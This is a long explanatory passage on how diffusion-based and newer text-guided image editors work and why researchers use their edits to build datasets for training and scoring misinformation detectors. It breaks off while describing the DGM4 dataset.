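# Text-guided image editing as a source of training data for misinformation detectors

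## What is a text-guided edit, and why train misinformation detectors on one?

A text-guided edit is a change that a generative model makes to a real image to match a written description of the result. Many of these models, called editors, are diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise. Suppose a newspaper runs a photograph with the caption "A delegate holds an umbrella outside the hall". Someone changes the caption to "A delegate holds a placard outside the hall" and gives the photograph and the new caption to an editor. The editor replaces the umbrella with a placard, and can leave the doorway, the steps and the delegate's face as they were. The result is a picture of something that never happened, with a caption that describes the picture accurately.

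Researchers use edits like this one to train and test detectors, which judge whether an image, alone or with its caption, is manipulated or misleading. Because the same altered sentence determines both the new caption and the new pixels, the two agree, and a detector cannot identify the fake by finding a contradiction between them. The researchers also have the original photograph and know what changed, which is rarely true of a fake found online. They hope that a detector trained on many such image-caption pairs will also flag fakes that strangers post.

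### Three kinds of visual misinformation

The delegate's photograph could mislead even unedited, if someone posted the original with a caption that gave the wrong city or year. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) call this a context manipulation in *AMMeBa*, a large survey of the media in fact-checked claims. One of their examples is a picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that people shared as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya.

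An edited photograph is a real picture that someone has partly changed, by hand or with an editor. Examples include the placard and the much-shared picture of a shark in a flooded subway. In a wholly generated scene, the model produces everything, including the delegate, the hall and the placard.

These fakes call for different detectors. For an edited photograph, Jia, Huang and colleagues distinguish two tasks in *AutoSplice*, image-level and pixel-level forgery detection. Image-level detection classifies the whole picture as manipulated or authentic. Pixel-level detection, or localization, classifies every pixel, so a good localizer would mark the placard and leave the doorway unmarked. Many localizers look for a region that does not fit its surroundings, for instance in its noise pattern or traces of repeated JPEG compression. A wholly generated scene needs only image-level detection,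 since the model made every pixel and there is no boundary between edited and original regions to find.

Neither task helps with a genuine photograph under a false caption, because the image hasn't been altered. The detector has to check the image against the caption instead. This is feasible when the caption mentions a placard and the picture shows an umbrella, but much harder when the only false detail is the year, since nothing visible contradicts it. Dufour and colleagues point out that such cases require comparing several claims about the same image and working out which came first, which means finding other copies of the picture.

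Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of fake-news detection with models that process both images and text, treat authenticity and consistency as separate quantities. For consistency, a model converts the caption and the image into two vectors in a shared space and computes

D = 1 − sim(caption, image),

where sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A large D signals a contradiction. The original umbrella photograph under the placard caption should therefore get a higher D than the edited photograph under the same caption. Editing the pixels lowers the score that might have exposed the false caption, and the authenticity check has to do the work instead. The consistency check is shaky even where it applies: Ai and colleagues note that large vision-language models have systematic trouble with negation, with spatial relations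 and with which attribute belongs to which object.

Dufour and colleagues had human raters annotate claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks, collected through November 2023. Images presented in a false context outnumbered those with altered or synthetic pixels at every point for which they had enough data. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023, then rose quickly until they were nearly as common among content manipulations as conventional photo edits.

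*Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent data. It covers 26,979 posts with images from X, all of which drew a Community Note, the platform's crowd-written correction, between January 2021 and January 2026. A vision-language model sorted the posts by how the image misled. The largest category, with over 7,000 posts, was slanted material, such as a claim that exaggerates what the image shows. This category falls outside the three kinds above, and a forgery detector or a simple caption check would probably miss it. Manipulated images were about as common as fake images, a category that includes forged documents and staged scenes as well as AI output. Human experts judged 79.3% of a sample of the model's labels correct, so small differences between categories are unreliable.

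Fact checkers in Europe also regularly deal with content created or manipulated with AI. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checking organisations, publishes a monthly count of fact-checking articles about such content. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports 210 out of 1,361 articles in June 2026, or 15%. In February, the count was 211 out of 1,253, or 17% (EDMO, 2026). Both figures cover video and other media as well as still images.

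None of these counts isolates text-guided edits. Dufour and colleagues put an image in their AI category if a model generated it "in whole or in part", so the delegate with the placard would be counted with wholly invented scenes. EDMO also counts creation and manipulation together. Borenstein and colleagues sort manipulated images by what changed (an addition, a removal, a replacement, altered text), not by the tool used. The case for training on text-guided edits is therefore that a caption check is weak against a fake whose picture and words agree, not that such edits are the usual form of visual misinformation.

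### Why researchers manufacture fakes

Researchers have long wanted to train detectors on real fakes but have mostly lacked the material. In 2005 a group at Columbia University wrote in *Columbia Photographic Images and Photorealistic* that suitable images for this research, especially fake ones, "are not readily available". The shortage mattered more once deep neural networks arrived, because they need large training datasets. Novozamsky (2020), in *IMD2020*, named this need as one of the major obstacles to repeating the networks' success in image forensics.

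Jia and colleagues tested five image-level detectors, all trained on the same 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a generator called ProGAN. By comparison, *IMD2020*, a dataset from UTIA, an institute of the Czech Academy of Sciences, has 2,010 manipulated images from the internet. The dataset is valuable because each image comes with its original and an edit mask, a map of the pixels that count as edited, but people had to draw those masks by hand.

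The original is often missing. For Cardiff University's *Forged real images throughout history (FRITH)*, researchers collected 255 historic forgeries but could obtain authentic versions of only 155. Dufour and colleagues found that fact checks of manipulated images presented the unaltered original less and less often, with a marked drop in 2023. They attribute part of the drop to AI images that never had an original. Without the original, a researcher cannot subtract one image from the other to see what changed, so a localizer has nothing reliable to learn from.

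Real cases also disappear. Borenstein and colleagues tried to assemble images, claims and articles from the dataset of Dufour and colleagues, starting with 59,358 candidate entries. After downloading, filtering and removing duplicates, they had 3,629. Some of that loss came from their own quality rules, but it shows that a catalogue of documented fakes can yield far fewer usable training examples than it has entries.

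Manufactured fakes avoid these difficulties because their maker can keep the original, record which region was edited, and produce as many examples as the method allows. But there is no guarantee that they resemble what people post to deceive.

### Copy-move and splicing datasets

Before generative editors, researchers made forgeries mostly by copying parts of existing photographs. In a copy-move forgery, someone copies part of a photograph to another place in it, for example by covering the umbrella with patches of the wall behind it. In splicing, the copied part comes from a different photograph, such as a placard cut from a picture of a march and pasted into the delegate's hand. Manual retouching then hides the joins by resizing, blurring or recolouring.

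The early material, such as Columbia's first splicing dataset, was very unlike news photographs. According to Columbia University's *Introduction to Columbia Image Splicing Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the dataset's makers traced an object in Photoshop, pasted it into another picture without smoothing the edge, and cut out a block of 128 × 128 pixels that contained part of the boundary. For blocks of uniform texture, they copied a strip 20 pixels wide to another position in the same block, imitating a forger who patches the hole left by a removed object. The dataset has 912 spliced and 933 authentic blocks. A block that small would show only a corner of the placard and a bit of sleeve, which is enough to study the statistics of an edge but little more. The makers assumed that their source photographs were unedited but had not confirmed this with the photographers, and they called the dataset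 a "preliminary effort".

Other groups automated the pasting. The *image manipulation dataset* from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) provides 48 base images with matching snippets, some of which can hide a person behind copied background. A script inserts the snippets, optionally rescaling them or adding compression artifacts, and computes the edit mask. The masks are exact, but all the variations come from the same 48 scenes.

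CASIA v2 became the best-known of the larger sets. *Deep Matching and Validation Network* (2017) describes it as 7,200 authentic images and 5,123 altered by hand in Photoshop, with operations such as resizing, deforming and blurring. That paper counts 3,302 copy-move forgeries, while *SARIF* (2026) counts 3,274; the rest are splices. The 2017 paper also notes that no ground-truth splicing masks were available, so anyone training a localizer on CASIA had to reconstruct them first.

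Jia and colleagues list the sizes of the main older datasets:

| Dataset | Year | Forged images | Authentic images | Origin of the forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia (blocks) | 2004 | 912 | 933 | Cut and paste |
| Columbia (larger images) | 2006 | 180 | 183 | Random regions |
| CASIA v1 | 2013 | 921 | 800 | Manual |
| CASIA v2 | 2013 | 5,123 | 7,200 | Manual |
| NIST16 | 2016 | 564 | 875 | Manual |
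| Coverage | 2016 | 100 | 100 | Manual |
| Realistic Tampering | 2016 | 220 | 220 | Manual |
| IMD2020 | 2020 | 2,010 | 414 | Internet |

The eight datasets together contain about 10,000 forged images, and half of those are in CASIA v2, so any peculiarity of that dataset has a wide effect. *Improving the experimental analysis of tampered image detection algorithms for biometric systems* (Cattaneo, Roscigno and Ferraro Petrillo, 2018) found some. An existing algorithm for finding tampered JPEG images performed very well on CASIA, and versions tuned to the dataset's statistical artifacts did better still. The original and the tuned versions all performed much worse on a new dataset built to be free of those artifacts, which showed that part of the high score had come from how the CASIA images were prepared. These collections are still in use. *SARIF*, for example, includes both CASIA versions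 and Columbia among its datasets.

The older datasets are also limited for studying misinformation because they contain only images, with no captions for a forged image to agree or disagree with. Text-guided editing provides a caption with almost no extra work, since the words that steer the edit can also serve as the caption. Jia and colleagues used them this way in AutoSplice, for which they had the model DALL-E 2 redraw objects in news photographs. Text-guided editing also avoids the tracing and blending that kept hand-made datasets small.

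### How researchers score a detector

A detector usually gives each image a score, with higher numbers for more suspicious images. AUROC (sometimes written AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen real image. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real images score 0.6 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

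AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks images, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how well one would work in practice. If every fake scores 0.3 and every real image 0.1, the AUROC is 1, yet a newsroom that flags only images above 0.5 would miss every fake. Anyone who uses a detector has to choose such a threshold, and other measures describe how well the detector performs at that threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic images that the detector flags as manipulated. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of authentic images accepted.

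A detector tested on 100 fakes and 1,000 authentic photographs might flag 60 of the fakes and 100 of the authentic photographs. It would catch 60% of the fakes and accept 90% of the authentic photographs, so its false-positive rate would be 10% and its balanced accuracy (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%. Its ordinary accuracy would be 960 correct answers out of 1,100, or about 87%. A detector that accepted every image would catch no fakes but have a higher ordinary accuracy, about 91%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The false-positive rate also matters on its own because authentic photographs usually far outnumber fakes. In this test, 100 of the 160 flagged images are authentic.

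The common measure for localizers is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true edited regions divided by their combined area. Suppose the placard covers 10,000 pixels and the localizer marks 8,000, of which 6,000 lie on the placard. The combined area is 10,000 + 8,000 − 6,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5. Measuring the share of pixels labeled correctly would be far more lenient. If the photograph has a million pixels, a localizer that marks nothing labels 99% of them correctly but has an IoU of 0.

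IoU doesn't measure how much of an authentic photograph a localizer wrongly marks. Because the photograph has no edited region, marking a single pixel gives an IoU of 0, the same as marking the entire picture, and correctly marking nothing gives zero divided by zero. Reports of a localizer's IoU on edited images therefore also have to include its false-positive rate on authentic ones.

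## How does a diffusion model change a real photograph to match new words?

Researchers first developed diffusion models to generate whole images from random noise. An editing method uses the same process to change part of a photograph, such as turning a delegate's umbrella into a placard, but it also needs a way to preserve the doorway, the steps and the delegate's face. Editing methods differ mainly in how they preserve such details.

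### Adding noise and predicting it

To train a diffusion model, its developers take clean images and add noise to them. Let x_0 stand for the pixel values of a photograph, and e for equally many random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Text-Image Inconsistency Using Diffusion Models*, write the noisy image at step t as

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e.

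The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so x_t goes from an almost clean photograph to almost pure noise. Suppose one dark pixel of the umbrella has the value −0.25, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and its random number is 1. At a step where a_t = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4.

The formula above combines many small steps of adding noise into one. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), the paper on an early text-guided editor from OpenAI, defines each step as multiplying the previous image by √b_t, for some b_t just below 1, and adding fresh noise with variance 1 − b_t. If the noise so far has variance 1 − a_(t−1), the next step changes the variance to b_t(1 − a_(t−1)) + (1 − b_t), which simplifies to 1 − b_t·a_(t−1). Setting a_t = b_t·a_(t−1) gives the formula, so training software can jump to any noise level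 in a single calculation.

A neural network then receives x_t and t and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

L = average of ‖e − ê(x_t, t)‖²,

where ê is the prediction and the average runs over many images, steps and draws of noise. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the photograph, since rearranging the first formula gives

estimated x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √a_t.

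If the network predicts noise of 0.9 for the umbrella pixel, where the right answer is 1, the estimate of the original pixel is (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = −0.175, slightly lighter than the true −0.25. The network can't estimate the noise from the value 0.4 alone, because countless combinations of pixel and noise produce 0.4. It also has to use the neighbouring pixels and what it has learned about photographs, for instance that umbrella fabric is smooth, so speckle on it is probably noise.

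To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. A single large step would produce a blur, because many different photographs could match a very noisy image, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is close to their average. Each small step rules out some of those photographs, so the next prediction can be sharper. Nichol and colleagues used 150 steps for most of the images in their paper and 100 for the edits.

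### Steering the result with a caption

The process described so far has no input that specifies a placard. In GLIDE, a language network converts the caption into a series of vectors, roughly one per word, and passes them to the image network's attention layers. At each position in the image, these layers compute a weight for every word and use the words in proportion to their weights. The word "placard" gets a high weight where a placard is forming. The training loss stays the same, except that the prediction ê(x_t, t, c) also depends on the caption c.

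A network trained this way tends to follow captions loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2021. Nichol and colleagues prepared GLIDE for it by blanking 20% of the captions during an extra round of training, so that the network could predict noise with or without a caption. At each step of generation they computed both predictions and extrapolated from one through the other:

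ê_guided = ê(blank) + s · (ê(caption) − ê(blank)).

The guidance scale s controls how strongly the caption affects the prediction. With s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the caption, and larger values exaggerate the difference the caption makes. Suppose the prediction for the umbrella pixel, whose noisy value is 0.4, is 0.9 without a caption and 0.7 with the placard caption. With s = 3, the guided prediction is 0.9 + 3 × (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.3. The estimated pixel value is −0.175 with no caption, −0.025 with the placard caption and 0.275 with guidance, so guidance moves the pixel three times as far towards the white of a placard as the caption alone does. If both predictions for a pixel in the doorway are −0.4, the guided prediction is −0.4 at any scale.

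Human raters preferred guided images to unguided ones. Nichol and colleagues converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The difference in ratings corresponds to guided images winning about 73% of comparisons for photorealism and 78% for matching the caption. But stronger guidance makes the outputs less varied, and in an edit it can pull the picture further from the original photograph.

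Nichol and colleagues also tried steering with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. The images got high CLIP scores, but raters found them hardly more photorealistic than unguided images and a worse match to the caption than images made with classifier-free guidance. The researchers suspected that the process was finding images that fooled CLIP. A detector that uses such a score to check whether a caption fits a picture could be fooled in the same way, because an editor that optimises the score can raise it more than the visible match justifies.

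### Working on a compressed image

A one-megapixel colour photograph contains about three million numbers, and running a large network over all of them dozens of times takes a lot of computation. GLIDE works at 64 × 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model enlarges the result to 256 × 256. Most later systems follow the latent diffusion design, which Rombach and colleagues published in 2022 and which became known through Stable Diffusion.

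Latent diffusion uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand. The encoder compresses a photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder reconstructs the photograph from it. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, a 48-fold reduction. The diffusion equations stay the same, except that the latent replaces x_0, and the decoder runs once at the end.

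Encoding and decoding the delegate's photograph, with no other edits, would still change it slightly, mostly in fine detail such as small lettering or distant faces. A test by Nichol and colleagues shows how much this can matter to viewers, though it used the autoencoder from the first DALL-E, which was unusually blurry. At one setting of DALL-E, raters found GLIDE's image more photorealistic than DALL-E's in 89% of comparisons. When the researchers passed GLIDE's images through DALL-E's autoencoder, the figure fell to 72%. At another setting, it fell from 87% to 66%.

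Newer autoencoders lose far less information, but an editor that decodes a whole latent still rewrites every pixel, including those of the doorway. This produces a fully regenerated edit. If the software then pastes the original pixels back outside the edited region, the result is a spliced edit.

### Inpainting inside a mask

The most direct way to preserve the doorway is inpainting, in which the user masks the umbrella and supplies a caption, and the editor replaces only the masked area. An ordinary diffusion model can do this without further training. The software generates a whole image, but after every step it overwrites the area outside the mask with the original photograph, with noise added to match that step.

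Nichol and colleagues found that this shortcut sometimes left artifacts along the edge of the mask. They attributed this to the network receiving only a noised version of the surroundings. In the early steps, that version contains almost no information about the delegate's arm or the light on the wall, yet those steps determine the placard's position and rough shape.

They therefore trained GLIDE specifically for inpainting. They erased random regions of training images and gave the network the rest of each image, without noise, as three extra colour channels, plus a fourth channel for the mask. The connections to the new channels started at zero, so the network at first behaved as before and gradually learned to use them. The trained model could give a man red hair or a white hat, or put zebras in a field, in a style and lighting that matched the rest of the picture.

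A mask also prevents changes that the edit needs. If an edit replaces a delegate's umbrella with a placard and the mask covers only the umbrella, the umbrella's shadow stays on the steps.

### Editing without drawing a mask

Meng and colleagues published SDEdit a few months before GLIDE. Their method adds noise to an image up to an intermediate step and then removes it. Moderate noise destroys fine detail but leaves large shapes and colours, so SDEdit keeps the rough layout of the original and generates new detail across the whole picture. Nichol and colleagues combined SDEdit with captions. In one of their examples, the model turned a user's rough sketch and the words "a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat" into a realistic edit.

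The difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. At a_t = 0.64, the photograph has a weight of 0.8 and the noise 0.6, and the model would probably recover an umbrella regardless of the caption. At a_t = 0.04, the weights are 0.2 and about 0.98. The model can then replace the umbrella, but it will also give the delegate a different face.

Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz and colleagues, 2022) preserves the layout more selectively, using the attention weights described above. The weights for one word form a map of where in the picture that word takes effect. The method generates an image for the umbrella caption and records the maps, then starts again from the same noise with the placard caption and inserts the recorded maps. "Placard" then takes effect where "umbrella" did, and the other words take effect where they did before. The method generates every pixel afresh, so the original is preserved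 only through the shared noise and the maps. It should stop inserting the maps before the last step, or the placard may come out umbrella-shaped.

This works directly for pictures that the model generated, because the starting noise is available. A news photograph has no starting noise, so researchers find some by inversion, which means running a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards from the photograph to noise. Running it forwards again should reproduce the photograph, but each step introduces a small error and strong guidance magnifies the errors, so the result may show the delegate in a different jacket.

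Null-text Inversion, which Mokady and colleagues published later in 2022, corrects this drift. The method first inverts the photograph without amplified guidance and records every intermediate image. It then works back through these steps with full guidance, adjusting the vectors for the blank caption at each step until the result is close to the recorded image. The guidance formula includes the prediction for the blank caption, so adjusting these vectors can cancel the error without changing the network or the photograph's caption. The user can then replace "umbrella" with "placard" and apply Prompt-to-Prompt. The parts of the photograph that the edit preserves are close reconstructions, and the autoencoder limits their accuracy.

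DiffEdit (Couairon and colleagues, 2022) instead computes a mask from the two captions, so nobody has to draw one. The software adds noise to the photograph and makes one prediction with the umbrella caption and one with the placard caption. The two predictions are nearly the same in the doorway but differ on the umbrella, as 0.9 and 0.7 did in the example above. The software averages these differences over several draws of noise and applies a threshold to produce the mask. It then inverts the photograph and denoises it under the new caption, restoring the original latent outside the mask at every step so that it regenerates only the area inside.

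Huang and colleagues use the same calculation in D-TIIL, a system that locates the part of an image that contradicts its caption. They first adjust the caption's vectors until a diffusion model conditioned on them nearly reproduces the photograph, so that the adjusted vectors describe what the picture shows. They then compare the model's predictions for the adjusted vectors with its predictions for the real caption. The caption is probably wrong about the areas where the two differ most. Given the unedited photograph and the placard caption, the mask should fall on the umbrella.

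These methods handle object swaps better than changes of posture. To make the delegate wave, an editor has to move an arm and fill in the background behind it while keeping the same person. Imagic (Kawar and colleagues, 2022) makes such edits by fitting the model to a single photograph. It starts from the vectors for the new caption and adjusts them until the model roughly reproduces the photograph from them, then adjusts the network itself until the match is close. Finally, it blends the fitted vectors with those of the new caption. The adjusted network generates every pixel of the edited image from this blend while preserving the delegate's appearance. Fitting takes minutes per image, which is too slow for a large dataset. At five minutes each, 100,000 edits would occupy one machine for almost a year.

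### Learning from edit instructions

With InstructPix2Pix (2022), Brooks, Holynski and Efros removed the need for fitting on each image. They trained a model on examples of edits, so that a user could write an instruction such as "replace the umbrella with a placard". No large collection of such examples existed, so they made one. A language model took image captions and wrote an instruction and an altered caption for each. Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt then generated a "before" and an "after" picture from the two captions. None of the more than 450,000 examples contained a real photograph, but the trained model could edit real photographs.

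InstructPix2Pix receives the latent of the original photograph as an extra input and generates the complete result in one run. Its guidance formula has a scale for the photograph, s_I, and another for the text, s_T:

ê_guided = ê(none) + s_I · (ê(photo) − ê(none)) + s_T · (ê(photo, text) − ê(photo)).

A higher s_I keeps the output closer to the original, and a higher s_T makes it follow the instruction more strongly. Because no mask protects the doorway, the model preserves it only to the extent that it has learned to copy whatever the instruction doesn't require it to change.

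Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LocateEdit-Bench*, a dataset for testing localizers, that Prompt-to-Prompt and InstructPix2Pix often changed or damaged areas outside the target. An existing collection of edited images, OmniEdit, relied on similar older methods, so the researchers kept its real photographs and instructions but remade the edits with newer models.

### Editors in 2025 and 2026

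Those newer models were Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL, all of which researchers can download. Like InstructPix2Pix, they follow a written instruction and need no mask. Wu and colleagues call this approach the de facto standard and credit the improvement to better alignment between language and vision and to plentiful synthetic training data.

Most current open editors use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It treats an image as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and processes each one using information from all the others. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025, places the tokens of the original photograph in the same sequence as the noisy tokens of the new image. While the model generates the delegate's sleeve, it can use the tokens of the original sleeve directly to reproduce it.

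Many editors add a language model that can also process images. These editors encode the photograph twice, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Generalized Multi-Image Editing for Unified Multimodal Models*. One encoder extracts the photograph's meaning for the language model, which has to work out which object "the umbrella" refers to. An autoencoder supplies the visual detail that the diffusion transformer needs to reproduce the face and the stone. Qwen-Image-Edit has this structure, and FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, pairs its image transformer with a vision-language model from Mistral.

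The FLUX models use flow matching, which *Out of the Black Forest*, an article on the company's first model, calls "a form of diffusion". The noisy image now lies on a straight line between photograph and noise,

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · e, with t between 0 and 1,

and the network predicts the direction of the line, e − x_0. For the umbrella pixel the direction is 1 − (−0.25) = 1.25. At t = 0.6 the noisy value is 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.5, and going back by 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 recovers −0.25. The straighter the paths that the network learns, the larger the steps that the software can take without going astray.

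Black Forest Labs has since announced a third-generation model, which uses flow matching and was trained jointly on images, video and audio (*FLUX 3*, 2026). In October it released a small open version with 5.6 billion parameters (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). The base model of this version takes 50 steps, and a second model, trained to imitate it in fewer steps, takes 16. The faster model can generate a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, a graphics card for home computers. GLIDE needed 15 seconds on a data-centre processor to generate a 256 × 256 pixel image.

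The newest model is FLUX 3.1 Image, from 3 December 2026. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it edits a picture in about four seconds and costs $0.015 per one-megapixel image in its faster mode. At that price, 100,000 edits cost $1,500. Generating the images for a dataset is now a small expense, at least compared with paying people to check them.

Black Forest Labs has also reintroduced masks. In FLUX 3.1, a user can brush over part of a photograph to restrict the model's changes to those pixels. In one demonstration, a single seat in an auditorium turns yellow while the rows around it stay blue. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, the company's online service offers "pixel restoration", which preserves the unedited regions exactly. Running the downloaded model without such a step regenerates the whole image, so the same editor can leave very different traces depending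 on how someone uses it.

The leading closed editors come from Google and OpenAI, and they may not be diffusion models. Google released Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search*). Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the series as "built on Gemini", the company's family of language models, but that description fits several designs. OpenAI released its current model, ChatGPT Images 2.5, in September. Developers can choose between two versions, Sunburst for precise editing and Flare for speed (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*).

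Neither company appears to have published the architecture of its current image models. OpenAI said in 2025 that the image generator in GPT-4o was autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, as a language model produces text. Its successors may work the same way or combine this approach with diffusion. The traces a detector has learned from one kind of generator may therefore not appear in images from these models.

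### Why the placard fits the scene

When a diffusion model adds a placard to a photograph, it generates the placard in steps, and at each step it can use the surrounding picture to adjust the new pixels to the scene. A placard spliced in from another photograph keeps that photograph's lighting. If the sun was on the left there and is on the right here, the shading is wrong until the forger corrects it by hand.

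Training teaches the network to match new content to the rest of the photograph. Nichol and colleagues erased parts of training images and trained the network to restore the original content, including its shading. Filling a gap with an object lit from the wrong side would have increased the network's error. Over many examples, it learned that a bright left cheek goes with a bright left edge on whatever the person is holding, and that objects near a floor usually darken it. The resulting model, GLIDE, could add shadows and reflections to match a new object.

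The edges look natural for a similar reason. A pasted cut-out comes from one camera and its background from another, so the blur and noise differ on either side of the outline. A diffusion model generates the edge of the placard together with the strip of wall next to it, so the blur can change smoothly from one to the other. This holds when the model regenerates the whole image, and also when only the masked area is spliced into the original photograph, if the mask's boundary lies some distance from the object.

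InstructPix2Pix, an instruction-following editor, learned from synthetic "after" pictures, including any flaws in them. Xu and colleagues instead use a real photograph as the "after" picture and have an existing editor remove or replace an object in it to create the "before" picture. Any flaws this editor introduces are therefore in the input, and the model being trained learns to produce the real photograph. In the delegate example, the method would start with a real picture of someone holding a placard and remove the placard.

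These models learn which shadows usually accompany which scenes without having to calculate where the sun is, so the result can look right at a glance and still be geometrically impossible. Edited regions may also differ statistically from unedited ones. Wu and colleagues compared edited regions with their backgrounds in images from Qwen-Image-Edit and found the edited regions less colourful, darker and slightly richer in fine detail. They take this as a sign that edits are detectable. But the edited regions were mostly objects, and objects often differ from their backgrounds in unedited photographs too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the editing.

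### What still goes wrong

The most persistent fault is unrequested change. According to a Chinese technology commentary, 凤凰网's *GPT Image 2.5来了，OpenAI开始抄Banana的作业* (2026), asking OpenAI's previous model, Images 2.0, to alter one detail could change the whole picture and even shift the subject's position. In the delegate's photograph, adding the placard might also change the face slightly, add a step or alter the lettering above the door. A model that regenerates the whole image is prone to such errors because it has to reproduce a million pixels to change ten thousand, and the instruction doesn't cover the rest.

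Developers now advertise progress on this point. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promises more precise editing and better preservation of the people and objects in a user's photographs. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Nano Banana 2.1 is less likely to make unrequested edits than its predecessor, though it may still make some. Both statements rest on the companies' own accounts.

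Repeated editing makes the problem worse, because each round takes the previous output as its original. Small errors in the face or the stonework accumulate, and the picture may lose quality overall. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* that Images 2.5 holds up better over several rounds. A forger who wants to add the placard, then change its wording, then enlarge the crowd behind it would still do well to start each time from the original file or use a mask.

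Editing models can also carry out a request incorrectly. GLIDE failed on unusual objects such as "a car with triangular wheels", though later models have largely overcome this weakness. When a user supplies several pictures, a model may mix them up. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how many models join the tokens of all the input images into one sequence without clearly marking where each image ends. If asked to put the placard from the second picture into the delegate's hand in the first, such a model may take details from the wrong picture or return one of the inputs unchanged. They address this by inserting a learned separator between the images and giving all the tokens from one image a common label.

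It is hard to estimate how often edits fail from published examples, because developers select them. LocateEdit-Bench gives a rough indication. Wu and colleagues started the editing stage with about 400,000 pairs of photographs and instructions, already screened for plausibility, and ended with 231,000 edited images. They discarded the rest because an automatic check found the edit inaccurate or the background altered, or because they could not get a reliable outline of the edited object. More than 40% of the attempts did not produce a usable training example, even with four strong editors from 2025.

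## What goes wrong when the image and the caption are altered separately?

Several widely used datasets of false image-caption pairs were made with methods simpler than text-guided editing, so the image and caption often contradict each other. A detector trained on these pairs can learn to look for the contradiction, which is absent when a forger uses text-guided editing to make the photograph match the caption.

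### Three ways to relate the two changes

Suppose a forger uses separate programs to alter the delegate's photograph and its caption. One program replaces the delegate's face with a stranger's, while the other rewrites the caption to announce a resignation, with no information about the new face. The picture and caption in this separately altered pair match only by chance.

A forger can also make the changes in sequence, first swapping the face and then having a language model put the new person's name into the caption. The picture and the caption now agree, but because the image was edited first, the story has to fit whichever face was swapped in.

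Both changes can instead come from a single source, like the one sentence behind the placard and its caption, which produces a jointly edited pair. AutoSplice, by Jia and colleagues, and two other datasets, TIIL and T-IMPACT, were made roughly this way.

### Genuine photographs under the wrong captions

A photograph and caption can mislead together even if nobody alters either one. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) mismatched real photographs and captions from four news outlets. Random mismatches would have been too easy to spot, because CLIP could pick a caption's true photograph from among four random ones 97.4% of the time.

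The researchers therefore searched for convincing mismatches. They used photographs that had a high CLIP score for the caption, came with a similar caption about different people and places, or showed the same person at another event or the same kind of scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake, one search found a photograph of a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed. The researchers then discarded weak mismatches until CLIP gave the false photograph the higher score half of the time.

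The dataset has about 988,000 distinct pairs. Every caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so the caption alone doesn't reveal whether a pair is genuine. On a balanced mix of mismatches, a fine-tuned CLIP model classified 60.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 52.9% for a version that received only the image. A larger model reached 66.0%. People did about as well, scoring 65.6% on a sample of 200 pairs, half of them genuine. They tended to accept pairs as genuine, recognising 96.2% of the genuine ones but only 35.0% of the false ones.

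Detectors should look for contradictions between image and caption in NewsCLIPpings, because only their pairing is wrong. *VERITE* (2023), which introduced a benchmark designed to require both image and caption, confirms this for mismatched pairs in general. Detectors trained on three datasets of such pairs averaged 53.6% accuracy from images alone and 52.5% from captions alone, but did well when given both.

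### DGM4: random changes to faces and words

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, introduced DGM4, the best-known dataset with independent changes. They started from the same news collection as Luo and colleagues, kept the pairs about people, and made four kinds of change:

- A face swap replaces the largest face in the photograph with a random celebrity's.
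- An expression edit reverses the emotion on the face, for example from a smile to anger.
- A caption swap substitutes another caption that mentions the same person.
- A sentiment edit replaces the emotional words in the caption with words of the opposite sentiment.

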